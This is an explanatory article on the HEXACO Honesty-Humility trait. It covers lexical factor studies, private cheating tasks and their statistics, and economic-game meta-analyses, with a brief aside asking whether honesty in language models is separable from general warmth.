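# Honesty-Humility and general positivity: is honesty a separate trait in people and in AI systems?

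## What is Honesty-Humility, and what would it mean for it to be only general positivity?

Honesty-Humility is one of the six broad dimensions in the HEXACO model of personality, which the psychologists Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton proposed in the early 2000s. HEXACO stands for Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, eXtraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience. People who score high on Honesty-Humility say that they avoid deceiving or exploiting others even when they could get away with it, and that they don't want luxury or special treatment. The Big Five, a more widely used model, has no separate dimension for honesty.

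Honesty-Humility scores are related to how people behave. In a cheating task, people toss a coin or roll a die in private and report the result. Some results earn them money, and they can lie without any risk. Thielmann (2023), in *Cheating to benefit others*, reports that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found a medium-sized negative correlation between Honesty-Humility and this kind of cheating. Higher scorers tend to cheat less, though there are many exceptions.

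It is harder to say why high scorers cheat less. They may be specifically reluctant to exploit people. But people who credit themselves with one desirable quality, such as honesty, often credit themselves with others, so high scorers may instead just be kind, keen to look good, or of good character all round. In that case, honesty would be one sign among many of general positivity, which means scoring on the desirable side of many traits at once, whatever the cause.

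### The trait and its four facets

According to Lee and Ashton's *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, people with very high Honesty-Humility scores avoid manipulating others for personal gain, feel little temptation to break rules, and have no interest in lavish wealth or elevated status. People with very low scores flatter others to get what they want, break rules for profit, pursue material gain, and have a strong sense of their own importance. The dimension consists of four narrower traits, or facets. Each facet has two or three items in the short questionnaire in Ashton and Lee's *The HEXACO–60* (2009).

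- Sincerity is genuineness in dealing with people. Low scorers flatter others, or pretend to like them, to obtain favours. One item is about refusing to flatter one's way to a promotion, even in the belief that flattery would work.
- Fairness is the avoidance of fraud and corruption. One item is about the temptation to pass counterfeit money when certain of escaping detection.
- Greed avoidance is indifference to wealth, luxury and the signs of high status. One item is about the pleasure of owning costly things, and agreeing with it lowers the score.
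- Modesty is the view of oneself as an ordinary person with no claim to privileges. One item is about deserving more respect than the average person, and again agreement lowers the score.

Respondents answer each of the ten Honesty-Humility items on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers reverse the answers to items that describe someone low in the trait, then average all ten.

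Three of the ten items describe flattery that would succeed or a crime that would go undetected, so they closely match an experiment in which nobody can expose a lie. But none of the ten is about whether the person generally tells the truth. The closest are one about laughing at someone's bad jokes to get something and one about pretending to like someone to get favours. The questionnaire therefore measures reluctance to exploit people, including by deceit. Two of its four facets concern money, status and self-importance more than truthfulness.

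### How ratings of adjectives yield factors

Lee and Ashton took their six dimensions from studies of ordinary language. These "lexical" studies assume that the most important differences between people have become words, typically adjectives, so any major dimension of personality should have many adjectives that describe it (Ashton, Lee and Goldberg, 2007, *The IPIP–HEXACO scales*). A researcher collects the familiar personality adjectives of a language, asks several hundred people to rate how well each one describes them, and looks for adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together.

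A correlation measures how closely two ratings rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they follow a rising straight line exactly, at −1 they follow a falling one, and at 0 they have no linear relationship. Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of dimensions, called factors, that reproduce most of the correlations among the hundreds of adjectives. It treats each rating as a weighted sum of the person's positions on the factors, plus a remainder specific to that adjective. The weights are called loadings. If "sincere" loads 0.6 on a factor, "greedy" loads −0.5 on it, and the two words have nothing else in common, their ratings should correlate at 0.6 × −0.5, or −0.30.

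The method leaves the analyst to decide how many factors to keep and where to place the axes. The placement is a choice because rotating a set of factors, like turning the grid on a map, does not change how well they fit the data.

*One- Through Six-Component Solutions from Ratings on Familiar English Personality-Descriptive Adjectives* shows how the results change as one to six components (close relatives of factors) are extracted from the self-ratings of 559 people on 449 English adjectives. With one component, the result is mainly a contrast between desirable and undesirable characteristics, so the idea of general positivity has a real basis in the ratings. That component was much larger in peer ratings of 303 people. With five components, the result resembles the Big Five. With six, the content of Agreeableness and Emotional Stability regroups into HEXACO Agreeableness and variants of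 Emotionality and Honesty-Humility.

### From five factors to six

Researchers studied English first and found the Big Five: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Emotional Stability (whose opposite is Neuroticism, a proneness to negative emotion) and Intellect or Openness. Early Dutch and German studies seemed to agree. Saucier (2009), in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, traces the first anomaly to a 1994 Hungarian study, in which Szirmák and De Raad expected the Big Five but saw signs of six factors instead. Italian and French studies led to similar structures. According to Zhou, Saucier and colleagues (2009), researchers had readily found the Big Five in only 7 of the 15 languages studied by then, and in several of the others Agreeableness had split in two.

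Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *A Six-Factor Structure of Personality-Descriptive Adjectives*, brought together results from Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish and found a similar set of six factors. Saucier counted the words that recurred on each factor across the eight studies in their tables. On the Honesty-Humility factor, "honest" appeared in six studies, "sincere" and "hypocritical" in five, and "loyal", "conceited" and "greedy" in four. Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO personality factors in the indigenous personality lexicons*, derived six factors from 449 frequently used English adjectives and found that they matched questionnaire measures of the HEXACO dimensions. A separate Polish study by Gorbaniuk (2013), with 547 adjectives and 624 people aged 16 to 80, also found six factors, one of them Honesty.

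As Saucier points out, the evidence is limited because the 2004 synthesis included only studies that already showed the six-factor pattern. He therefore examined eight other studies, in seven languages including Chinese, Filipino, Hebrew and Turkish, that used a wider range of words, including strongly evaluative ones like "wicked". Six factors recurred in these studies too, and the earlier six-factor model captured the content of these factors better than the Big Five did. But six is not a universal number. *Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure* (2014) reports a joint analysis of 11 lexical studies in which only three components, dynamism, affiliation and order, formed the common core.

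Lexical studies in many languages find that the words for honesty, modesty and greed form a group somewhat separate from the words for good temper. That is a reason to measure the two groups separately, but it does not yet show that a separate Honesty-Humility measure predicts anything that a general measure of niceness would miss.

### Two traits called Agreeableness

The Big Five and HEXACO models both have a dimension called Agreeableness, but its content differs between them. Denissen, Soto and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating prosocial vs. antisocial trait content in Big Five measurement*, call the shared label confusing. They describe HEXACO Agreeableness as a blend of high Big Five Agreeableness and low Neuroticism that covers anger but not compassion. For the broad Big Five trait, they adopt five facets: compassion, affability, trust, morality and modesty. The Big Five Inventory–2,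 a common questionnaire, covers only the first three, while longer questionnaires such as the NEO Personality Inventory cover all five.

| | HEXACO Agreeableness | Big Five Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Patience and forgiveness as against anger | Kindness and cooperativeness as against antagonism |
| Facets | Forgivingness, gentleness, flexibility, patience | Compassion, affability, trust; in some questionnaires also morality and modesty |
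| Bad temper | Central to the low end | Partly counted under Neuroticism |
| Honesty and modesty | Left to Honesty-Humility | Included in some questionnaires, absent from others |
| Correlation with Honesty-Humility (Ashton and Lee: students; community adults) | .26; .25 | .41; .34 |

In the same samples, the two Agreeableness scales correlated with each other at .57 and .51, so a person's score on one only roughly predicts their score on the other. The Big Five figures come from a short form of the NEO questionnaire. Sympathy does not clearly belong to any one factor in the HEXACO model. In their history of the inventory, Lee and Ashton explain that soft-hearted traits "migrate" between Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness and Emotionality in lexical studies, and that they added a separate Altruism scale for this reason.

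Lee and Ashton (2016), in *Psychometric Properties of the HEXACO-100*, distinguish Honesty-Humility from HEXACO Agreeableness by the situation in which each matters. They define Honesty-Humility as fairness towards people whom one could get away with exploiting, and Agreeableness as patience with people who may be treating one unfairly. Psychologists call the first active cooperation and the second reactive cooperation. Someone who never cheats on his expenses but holds grudges for years is high on Honesty-Humility and low on Agreeableness. A large meta-analysis of 436 independent samples, *The Nomological Net of the HEXACO Model of Personality*, is consistent with this distinction. It found that Honesty-Humility was distinctively linked with exploitation, and Agreeableness with obstruction.

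The two traits nonetheless overlap, and how much depends on who fills in the questionnaire. Lee and Ashton found a correlation of .30 among 2,868 students and .42 among about 100,000 visitors to their website. Among the first 8,233 visitors, the correlation was only .28. It rose after mass-market newspapers sent readers to the site through articles with headlines such as "How Machiavellian Are You?" A correlation of .30 means that the two scores share 9 per cent of their variance (the square of .30), and .42 means about 18 per cent. Lee and Ashton expect some overlap because a person needs both traits to be cooperative in everyday life.

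### Three rival explanations of honest conduct

When an outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether someone cheated, researchers often report an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of the outcome change when a trait rises by one standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If half of the people with average scores cheat, their odds of cheating are 1 to 1. With an odds ratio of 0.5, the odds for people one standard deviation higher would be 1 to 2, so a third of them would cheat.

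Incremental validity is how much a trait improves a prediction that already uses other traits. A small improvement is weak evidence that the trait is separate from the others. Every questionnaire has some measurement error, so even a second questionnaire for the same trait would improve the prediction slightly.

On one account, Honesty-Humility is part of Agreeableness, and people refrain from cheating because they are kind. Denissen and colleagues defend a version of the first claim, having tried and failed to build an honesty scale that was distinct from Big Five Agreeableness. If the account also holds for conduct, patient, forgiving and trusting people should cheat less, about as reliably as people high in Honesty-Humility do, and Honesty-Humility should have almost no incremental validity over Agreeableness. Either trait should also predict whether people cooperate both with someone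 who cannot retaliate and with someone who has already wronged them. If Lee and Ashton are right, Honesty-Humility should predict the first kind of cooperation and HEXACO Agreeableness the second.

The choice of questionnaire can spoil this test. A Big Five Agreeableness scale with items on morality and modesty may predict cheating very well, but partly because those items measure Honesty-Humility. Its success would show that honesty can be classified as part of Agreeableness, not that kindness produces honesty. A fairer test compares Honesty-Humility with HEXACO Agreeableness, or with the compassion and trust facets of Big Five Agreeableness.

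Another explanation is that people can describe themselves on questionnaires as better than they are, for example by claiming they would never take a bribe. If Honesty-Humility scores mainly reflect this kind of flattery, they should correlate with other flattering self-reports but not with evidence from other sources, such as friends' ratings. In a cheating task, they should predict nothing, or even predict more cheating, because someone who lies on a questionnaire has little reason to report a die roll truthfully.

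The link that Thielmann describes counts against this crude version but is compatible with a subtler one. People who care about seeing themselves as good may both describe themselves favourably and behave well in private to protect that self-image. If so, an impression management scale, which is meant to detect people who describe themselves too favourably, should predict honest conduct at least as well as Honesty-Humility does, and adding Honesty-Humility should not improve the prediction.

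The broadest rival explanation is a general factor of personality, a single statistical factor on which all desirable traits load. Suppose that Honesty-Humility loads 0.6 on this factor, Extraversion 0.5 and honest conduct 0.4, and that nothing else connects them. The two traits should then correlate at .30 with each other, and at .24 and .20 respectively with honest conduct. Cheerful, sociable, organised and curious people would all cheat less for the same reason that modest people do, with each trait's effect in proportion to its loading. Holding the general factor constant would remove the link between Honesty-Humility and cheating. This explanation requires all desirable traits to correlate with one another, but in the self-reports that Lee and Ashton collected from students and website visitors, Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness were the only pair of HEXACO traits that correlated above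 .20.

Self-flattery is easy to confuse with the general factor, because a habit of rating oneself favourably on everything would itself produce a general factor in self-ratings. Friends' ratings remove self-flattery, but a friend's liking or dislike can affect the ratings of every trait. Only observed conduct is free of both biases. If Honesty-Humility is a separate trait, self-ratings and friends' ratings of it should both predict who exploits others, even after researchers control for the other traits and impression management. The competing explanations could also each be partly right, in which case these controls would weaken the link without eliminating it.

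A similar question applies to language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, which developers train to be helpful, friendly and honest. If a model's honesty is only part of a generally good disposition, then training that makes the model warmer should also make it more truthful, and training that corrupts it in some unrelated way should make it lie. If honesty is a separate trait, a model could become warmer but less honest.

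## Does Honesty-Humility predict who cheats when nobody can check?

Some people tell the truth only because lying is risky. To test whether people who describe themselves as honest also behave honestly, researchers therefore use cheating tasks, in which participants can gain by lying without being caught. The researchers can't tell which participants lied, but they can estimate how many in a group did, and whether low scorers on Honesty-Humility lied more often than high scorers.

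### The coin toss and the die roll

In the coin-toss task, participants toss a coin in private and report whether it landed on the winning side, such as heads. In the die-roll task, they report whether a private roll showed a target number, such as four. "Yes" earns a payment, often five euros, and "no" earns nothing. Both tasks are common. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 565 experiments on dishonesty. *May the odds — or your personality — be in your favor* (Schild, Moshagen and colleagues, 2020) reports that these included 163 experiments with coin flips and 129 with die rolls.

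A "yes" doesn't prove that someone lied, because they may really have tossed heads. In a large group, though, luck evens out. If 1,000 people toss fair coins, about 500 should get heads, so if 700 report heads, many of them must have lied.

A short formula makes this exact. Let p be the chance of an honest win, and d the share of people who are prepared to lie. Those people say "yes" whatever the coin or die shows, so they add d to the share of "yes" answers. The others, a share of 1 − d, say "yes" only when they really win, so they add (1 − d)p. Together:

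P(yes) = d + (1 − d)p

Multiplying out the bracket gives P(yes) = p + d(1 − p). Subtracting p and dividing by 1 − p then gives the unknown share:

d = (P(yes) − p) / (1 − p)

In a 2018 experiment by Thielmann and Hilbig with 200 participants, the chance of winning was 25 per cent, but 45 per cent of people reported a win. The share of people prepared to lie, d, is therefore 0.20 / 0.75, or about 27 per cent. Out of every 100 people, about 27 were prepared to lie, but about 7 of them won by luck and had no need to. About 18 of the other 73 also won. So roughly 20 of the 45 reported wins were false, but nobody can tell which ones.

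The formula assumes that nobody denies a real win, which *Measuring Individual Dishonesty Using (Repeated) Probabilistic Lying Games* (Harmon, 2021) describes as a routine assumption in such studies. If some winners said "no", the formula would underestimate how many people were prepared to lie.

### From six experiments to sixteen

In *When the cat's away, some mice will play*, Hilbig and Zettler (2015) ran six experiments with different cheating tasks, payments and groups of people. Honesty-Humility was the only trait that consistently predicted cheating. In one experiment, 88 students had a one-in-six chance of winning five euros, and 45.5 per cent claimed to have won. After accounting for the wins expected by chance, an estimated 35 per cent of the students were prepared to lie. In another, 107 people with an average age of 44 had a one-in-four chance of winning, and 50.5 per cent claimed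 a win, so an estimated 34 per cent were prepared to lie.

A separate research group in Switzerland found the same link. In *Lucky, Competent, or Just a Cheat?*, Kleinlogel, Dietz and Antonakis (2018) had 195 university students play a dice game and report their own results. The reported results determined how many tickets each student received for a cash lottery. Students with high Honesty-Humility scores were less likely to cheat.

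The typical study had about 200 participants, which can be enough to show that a link exists but not how strong it is, especially when luck makes it hard to tell who cheated. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Who lies?* that a study would need at least 3,200 participants to have a good chance of telling a small effect from none. They therefore combined the raw data of 16 studies, including three of Hilbig and Zettler's. They also corrected the usual statistical method, which makes the link look weaker than it is.

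### Why ordinary logistic regression understates the link

Logistic regression is the standard way to relate a score to a yes-or-no outcome. It assumes that each rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds of the outcome by the same factor, the odds ratio. In a cheating task, researchers can see who answers "yes" but not who is lying. Even a perfectly honest person says "yes" by luck with probability p, which narrows the gap in "yes" rates between honest and dishonest people.

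Suppose 38.1 per cent of people one standard deviation below the average on Honesty-Humility are prepared to lie, compared with 14.8 per cent of people one standard deviation above it. The odds of lying are then 0.62 in the low group and 0.17 in the high group. Dividing the high group's odds by the low group's gives an odds ratio of 0.28 for a difference of two standard deviations. The odds ratio for one standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.53.

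If both groups toss a coin, the formula predicts that 69.1 per cent of the low group and 57.4 per cent of the high group will report a win. The same calculation on these percentages gives an odds ratio of 0.78. With a one-in-four chance of winning, it gives 0.70. People's honesty is the same in all three calculations, but an ordinary regression on the reported wins would make the trait look much less important. The error grows as the chance of an honest win rises.

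Moshagen and Hilbig proposed a remedy in 2017, which they called modified logistic regression. It applies the logistic curve to each person's probability of being prepared to lie, instead of to the "yes" answer:

dᵢ = exp(a + b·xᵢ) / (1 + exp(a + b·xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is person i's Honesty-Humility score in standard deviations from the average, a sets the general level of dishonesty, and b sets the effect of the trait. Putting dᵢ into the earlier formula gives the probability of a "yes" as dᵢ + (1 − dᵢ)p. A computer then finds the values of a and b that best fit the observed answers, and exp(b) is the odds ratio for lying itself. *RRreg* (Heck and Moshagen, 2018) describes a closely related method for surveys on sensitive subjects. Those surveys use a random device so that people can answer honestly without their answers directly revealing an embarrassing fact.

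Heck and colleagues extended the model to pool different studies. They gave each answer its own p, because some studies used coins and others used dice or longer odds, and they let the general level of dishonesty differ between studies. The correction removes the bias but not the noise from luck, so researchers still need large samples.

### What the pooled data show

All 16 studies offered real rewards for a "yes" and measured Honesty-Humility with the HEXACO questionnaire. They collected 5,002 responses from 4,855 people, 147 of whom did the task twice. About half the participants were women. The average age was 41, so this was not mainly a student sample.

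The share of people who lied varied widely between studies. In one study of 650 people, 26.3 per cent claimed a win that had a 25 per cent chance, which means that almost nobody lied. In another, 74.2 per cent of 472 people claimed to have won a coin toss, which suggests that about 48 per cent were prepared to lie. In a small study by Perugini and Leone, a camera filmed the die and the researchers dropped everyone who had really won. Six of the remaining 37 people falsely claimed a win. Across all the studies, Heck and colleagues estimated that 26.1 per cent of people were prepared to lie, with a plausible range from 19.2 to 34.4 per cent.

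The odds ratio for Honesty-Humility was 0.53, with a plausible range from 0.47 to 0.60, so the odds of lying roughly halve with each standard deviation increase in the trait. The example above used the study's real estimates that 38.1 per cent of people one standard deviation below the average were prepared to lie, against 14.8 per cent of those one standard deviation above it. At two standard deviations below and above, the estimates were 53.6 and 8.5 per cent. This is a medium to large effect by the usual conventions, but it still leaves a lot of uncertainty about whether any one person will lie. Most people with fairly low scores were honest, and the estimated probability of lying was below one half for 92.3 per cent of all participants.

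Age and sex don't explain the link. Women and older people tend to score higher on Honesty-Humility, so the trait might have predicted honesty only because those groups lie less. The odds of lying were about 14 per cent lower for every ten years of age, but did not differ between men and women. With age and sex in the model, the odds ratio for Honesty-Humility was 0.56. None of the other five HEXACO traits improved the prediction.

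Heck and colleagues also tested two of Lee and Ashton's predictions about how traits combine. Lee and Ashton expected exploitative people to cheat most if they are also impulsive and careless of rules (low in Conscientiousness), and to cheat less if they are also fearful (high in Emotionality). The data supported neither prediction. The result for fear makes sense if participants believed that nobody could catch them.

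The evidence calls for caution partly because it comes largely from one circle of researchers. Thirteen of the 16 studies involved at least one of the four researchers who later reanalyzed them. *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* (Bartoš, 2024) examined 286 statistical tests from 99 articles in the wider field and found signs that many unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished and that many published results would not replicate. The pooled estimate is less exposed to this problem than most, because Heck and colleagues used raw data and included unpublished studies from their own and related laboratories. The Swiss replication also strengthens the evidence. But large studies by unconnected teams would be better evidence than another pooling of the same data.

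### Does the questionnaire simply ask about cheating?

Some Honesty-Humility items closely resemble the behaviour they are meant to predict. One is about whether a person would steal a million dollars if they could never get caught. If people who admit they would steal then lie about a die roll, this may show only that they accurately answered a question about cheating, not that a broad trait of sincerity, fairness, modesty and indifference to wealth explains both the answer and the lie.

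Heck and colleagues analysed the four facets separately to test whether the items about crime produced the whole effect. If those items did, Fairness should predict lying and Modesty should not.

| Facet | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with the other three facets in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Fairness | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Greed avoidance | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Modesty | 0.64 | 0.75 |

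Modesty was about as good as Fairness at predicting lying, although believing that one deserves special respect has no obvious connection with misreporting a die roll. This is good evidence against the objection. The right-hand column is weaker evidence, because two or three items measure a facet only roughly, so the facets could add to one another's predictions even if they all reflected a single trait.

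Greed alone does not seem to explain the result either. In one experiment, Schild and colleagues added a separate greed questionnaire, with items such as "I always want more". Greed scores were strongly related to Honesty-Humility but did not significantly predict lying, whereas Honesty-Humility did, whether or not the model included greed.

Answering the questionnaire could also affect whether people cheat. Someone who has just said that she would never take a bribe may feel bound to act accordingly a few minutes later. In that case, the link between Honesty-Humility and cheating should weaken as people forget their answers. Half of the 16 studies left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the task, and the longest gap was about half a year. In these studies the link was, if anything, slightly stronger. The odds ratio for Honesty-Humility was 0.91 times as large after a delay,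 though the plausible range, from 0.77 to 1.07, includes no difference.

Heck and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The Bayes factor was 18 in favour of no difference over a link that weakens with time, and researchers usually treat anything above 3 as moderate evidence. So people are not just trying to match answers they remember. But a delay can't rule out a lasting wish to see oneself as honest, because someone with that wish would still have it months later.

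### Easier wins, higher stakes and watching eyes

A situation can make everyone cheat more without changing the difference between high and low scorers. A high chance of winning honestly seems to do this, since a lie is easier to believe, and perhaps easier to excuse, when the claimed result is likely. Heck and colleagues found no clear effect of this chance on lying, but it was between 16 and 50 per cent in nearly all their studies.

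Schild and colleagues tested a wider range of winning probabilities. They asked 1,595 Americans to toss a coin 15 times and report the number of heads. Some participants needed at least 12 heads to win 75 cents, a 1.76 per cent chance, and others needed at least 7, a 69.64 per cent chance. About 25 per cent were prepared to lie in the hard version and 53 per cent in the easy one. Participants had reported their Honesty-Humility two days earlier, and it predicted lying about equally well in both versions, with odds ratios of 0.58 and 0.54.

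They then repeated the test with 2,648 people in Britain. This time, participants chose one of either 50 or two strings of letters, wrote it down, and later said whether it matched a string on the screen. About 20 per cent were prepared to lie in the 50-string version and about 40 per cent in the two-string version. The odds ratio for Honesty-Humility was 0.61 with 50 strings and 0.81 with two. The link was weaker in the easier, two-string version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

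Klein, Thielmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the robustness of the association between Honesty-Humility and dishonest behavior*, found that the link between Honesty-Humility and cheating did not depend on the size of the payment or on whether participants stood to gain or lose money. Their two experiments had 322 and 552 participants. The Bayes factors in favour of no change were 5.7 for the size of the payment and 20.4 for gains versus losses. The sums in such experiments are modest, so the results can't show what people would do for a life-changing amount.

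*Engel und Dämonen auf dem Boden der Tatsachen*, the German Research Foundation's summary of a project behind several of these studies, reports that rewards and the risk of punishment affect how much people lie in general. People higher in Honesty-Humility tended to lie less in every situation the project tested except one, in which the lie benefited people in need.

In *On the impact of Honesty-Humility and a cue of being watched*, Pfattheicher, Schindler and Nockur (2019) showed some participants stylised pictures of eyes while they had the chance to cheat. If people who score high on Honesty-Humility are honest only because they worry about what others think, a reminder of being watched should make low scorers behave more like them. In a die-roll task with 192 people and a coin-toss task with 957, high scorers cheated less, and the eyes had no significant effect on cheating or on its link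 with Honesty-Humility. This is a weak test of the idea, because the pictures may not have made anyone feel watched.

In their second experiment, Kleinlogel and colleagues exposed 350 students to moral, neutral or immoral cues, then gave them a mathematics task that the students scored themselves. Students high in Honesty-Humility cheated little whatever the cue, while those low in it cheated more after immoral cues than after moral ones. This fits the idea that people high in the trait are consistently reluctant to cheat and that the behavior of people low in it depends more on the situation. But this is a single experiment, and the studies of payment, framing and odds found no such pattern.

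### A quiz in which the link did not appear

In most coin and die tasks, researchers don't know who lied, but Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2018), in *Memory-Based Deception Detection*, used a task in which they could tell. Students at the University of Amsterdam took an online quiz of ten questions, with extra course credit for getting all ten right. Eight questions were easy, but at most 6 per cent of people in a pilot study could answer each of the other two, one of which asked who coined the word "dinosaur". Students were told to work alone, but they could easily find the answers on the web. Anyone who got both hard questions right had almost certainly looked them up.

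Of the students who were free to choose, 175 cheated and 62 played fair, getting both hard questions wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, the cheats averaged 3.18 for Honesty-Humility and the 61 fair players with usable questionnaires averaged 3.30. The difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and the Bayes factor of 2.15 is only weak evidence for no difference.

The link seems to have been weaker here than in the coin and die tasks, so sample size alone probably does not fully explain this result. The gap was 0.22 standard deviations. By the conversion that Heck and colleagues use, their odds ratio of 0.53 corresponds to a gap of between 0.5 and 0.8, and a study of this size would usually detect a gap of 0.5.

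The study's design may be part of the reason. Geven and colleagues were mainly interested in lie detection, so they wanted many participants to cheat. They put the hard questions last and kept everyone on the quiz page for ten minutes, long after most would have finished the easy questions. Nearly three quarters of the students cheated. When the temptation is that strong and looking something up hardly feels like fraud, many people who score high on Honesty-Humility may cheat too. The type of task can't be the whole explanation, because Hilbig and Zettler found the link in a knowledge test that participants scored themselves, and Thielmann cites two later studies that found it when people exaggerated their results on an ability test. Heck and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the link is as reliable in these tasks as in those with coins and dice.

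### Do the same people cheat again?

A trait can predict cheating only if the same people tend to cheat on different occasions. Many psychologists have doubted that they do, and have attributed dishonesty mostly to circumstances. Having people toss a coin once in private and report the result can't settle this, because a reported win may be luck. Even two reported wins are weak evidence of cheating, since a quarter of honest people will win two tosses in a row.

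Although no individual's answers show whether that person lies consistently, researchers can estimate consistency from the share of a group who report two wins. Take the earlier example, in which 27 per cent are prepared to lie and the chance of winning is 25 per cent, and suppose that everyone does the task twice. If the same 27 per cent lie both times, about 31 per cent of people should report two wins. If a random 27 per cent lie each time, only about 20 per cent should.

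Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, developed a more elaborate statistical model for this purpose. They measured dishonesty on three occasions, up to three years apart, in a varied sample of 1,916 people. The tasks were a coin toss, a lottery and a "mind game", in which people privately choose something and then say whether it matches what they are shown. Lying sometimes earned participants money and sometimes spared them a tedious piece of work. In most comparisons, people who lied on one occasion were much more likely to lie on another. Honesty-Humility was related to lying and to how consistently people lied.

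This is stronger evidence for a lasting disposition than any single cheating task can provide. Memory or a passing mood can't easily explain the pattern, because years had passed and both the task and the reward had changed. But the three tasks were deliberately similar in structure. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, Thielmann says earlier research found little consistency because it compared very different situations, and she warns against generalising too readily across situations.

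Most cheating tasks also have an unusual victim. Schild and colleagues point out that participants in their own experiments lie to researchers they don't know and will never deal with again. In a standard coin or die task, a false "yes" costs the researchers money but takes nothing from other participants. Someone might be willing to take five euros from a university but not from a person.

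## Does it predict who exploits others in economic games?

In an economic game, the players' choices determine how much money each of them receives, and a selfish player usually gains at another participant's expense rather than the researchers'. The rules are simple enough to show who could have taken advantage of whom. A player can keep all the money without breaking a rule or deceiving anyone, so these games test whether people high in Honesty-Humility avoid exploiting others, not whether they tell the truth.

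### Five games, and who can exploit whom

- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. A dictator with €10 might give away €3 and keep €7, or keep it all.
- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts €2 out of €10, the proposer keeps €8. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing.
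- In the trust game, a trustor and a trustee might each start with €10. The trustor can send some of her money to the trustee, and the experimenter multiplies it, for example by three. If she sends €5, she has €5 left and he has €25. He can return €10, which leaves them with €15 each, or return nothing.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each has €5 and can keep it or pass it to the other player, and that money doubles when a player passes it on. If both pass it on, each ends up with €10. If both keep it, each has €5. If only one passes it on, that player ends up with nothing and the other has €15.
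- The public goods game applies the same idea to a group. In the version that Bartosch and Mischkowski (2023), in *The Importance of Reciprocity*, used, four players each received €2 and chose how much to put into a common pot, which was worth double when the group shared it out equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets €4. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, she ends up with €5 and they get €3 each.

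Dictators and trustees move last, so they can exploit the other player without facing a response. Players who meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma or public goods game can also exploit others without retaliation. Proposers are less free to do so, because a responder can punish a low offer. Trustors also depend on what the other player does next, and one who sends nothing may be cautious rather than greedy.

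Responders in the ultimatum game can't exploit anyone. They can only accept the split or give up their share to punish the proposer. Rejecting €2 out of €10 costs the responder €2 and the proposer €8. Trustees can also retaliate to some extent, by returning little to a trustor who sent little. So can players who meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma or public goods game.

### A separate prediction for each trait

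Lee and Ashton link Honesty-Humility to active cooperation (not exploiting others) and HEXACO Agreeableness to reactive cooperation (not retaliating). Both kinds help sustain reciprocal altruism, in which people help each other and each benefits over time. It can fail if one partner takes without giving or if the other can't forgive a lapse.

If the theory is right, Honesty-Humility should predict how much dictators give but not whether responders accept low offers. HEXACO Agreeableness should do the reverse.

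Hilbig, Zettler and colleagues (2013), in *It takes two*, tested both predictions. They first reanalysed published studies with 1,090 participants and found that Honesty-Humility predicted active cooperation but Agreeableness did not. They then ran an experiment with 410 people. In the dictator game, Honesty-Humility predicted generosity but Agreeableness did not. In the ultimatum game, Agreeableness was linked to not retaliating, while Honesty-Humility had no clear link with behaviour.

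The theory predicts this pattern, but one experiment of this size can't establish it firmly. With 410 people, chance typically shifts a correlation by about .05 in either direction. A trait whose true correlation is .10 in both games could easily appear to predict behaviour in one but not the other. More data were needed to show that the links really differ.

### What 770 studies show

In *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies, with about 152,000 participants from 46 countries, to examine how 51 traits relate to prosocial behaviour, meaning conduct that benefits others, often to one's own disadvantage. More than half of the 3,523 results were unpublished when they collected them, so a tendency to publish only successful studies is unlikely to have distorted the findings much.

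Across all the games, the correlation was .17 for Honesty-Humility, from 80 samples with 16,903 people, and .09 for HEXACO Agreeableness. Correcting for measurement error in the personality questionnaires raised these figures to .20 and .10. The corrected figures estimate how strong each link would be if the questionnaires were perfectly reliable.

Several other desirable traits (Extraversion, Conscientiousness, low Neuroticism and self-esteem) had practically zero correlation with prosocial behaviour, although the analyses of Extraversion and Conscientiousness each included more than 30,000 people. Openness had a small positive correlation of .07. This pattern counts against a general factor of personality as the explanation.

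The results for each role test the theory more directly. The table groups the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game with the commons dilemma, in which people draw on a shared resource that partly regrows, such as fish in a lake. All three are social dilemmas, meaning that the group does best if everyone cooperates but each member gains by not cooperating.

| Role | Chance to exploit | Honesty-Humility | HEXACO Agreeableness | Big Five Agreeableness |
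|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Strong | .26 | .11 | .16 |
| Trustee | Strong | .22 | .11 | .13 |
| Player in a social dilemma | Strong | .18 | .08 | .07 |
| Trustor | Weaker | .11 | .09 | .09 |
| Ultimatum proposer | Weaker | .09 | .06 | .08 |
| Ultimatum responder | None | .02 | .12 | .07 |

The correlations in the Honesty-Humility column closely follow the theory. They are highest where people can exploit others freely, lower where the other player can respond, and close to zero where exploitation is impossible. According to the *Supplemental Materials* to *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, the correlation was .20 in the prisoner's dilemma and .15 in both the public goods game and the commons dilemma. The trustee figure is less certain than most of the others because it comes from only seven samples.

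The type of game explained 71.4 per cent of the variation in the correlations for Honesty-Humility, so the role participants played accounts for most of the differences between those correlations. The figure does not measure how much of people's behaviour the trait explains.

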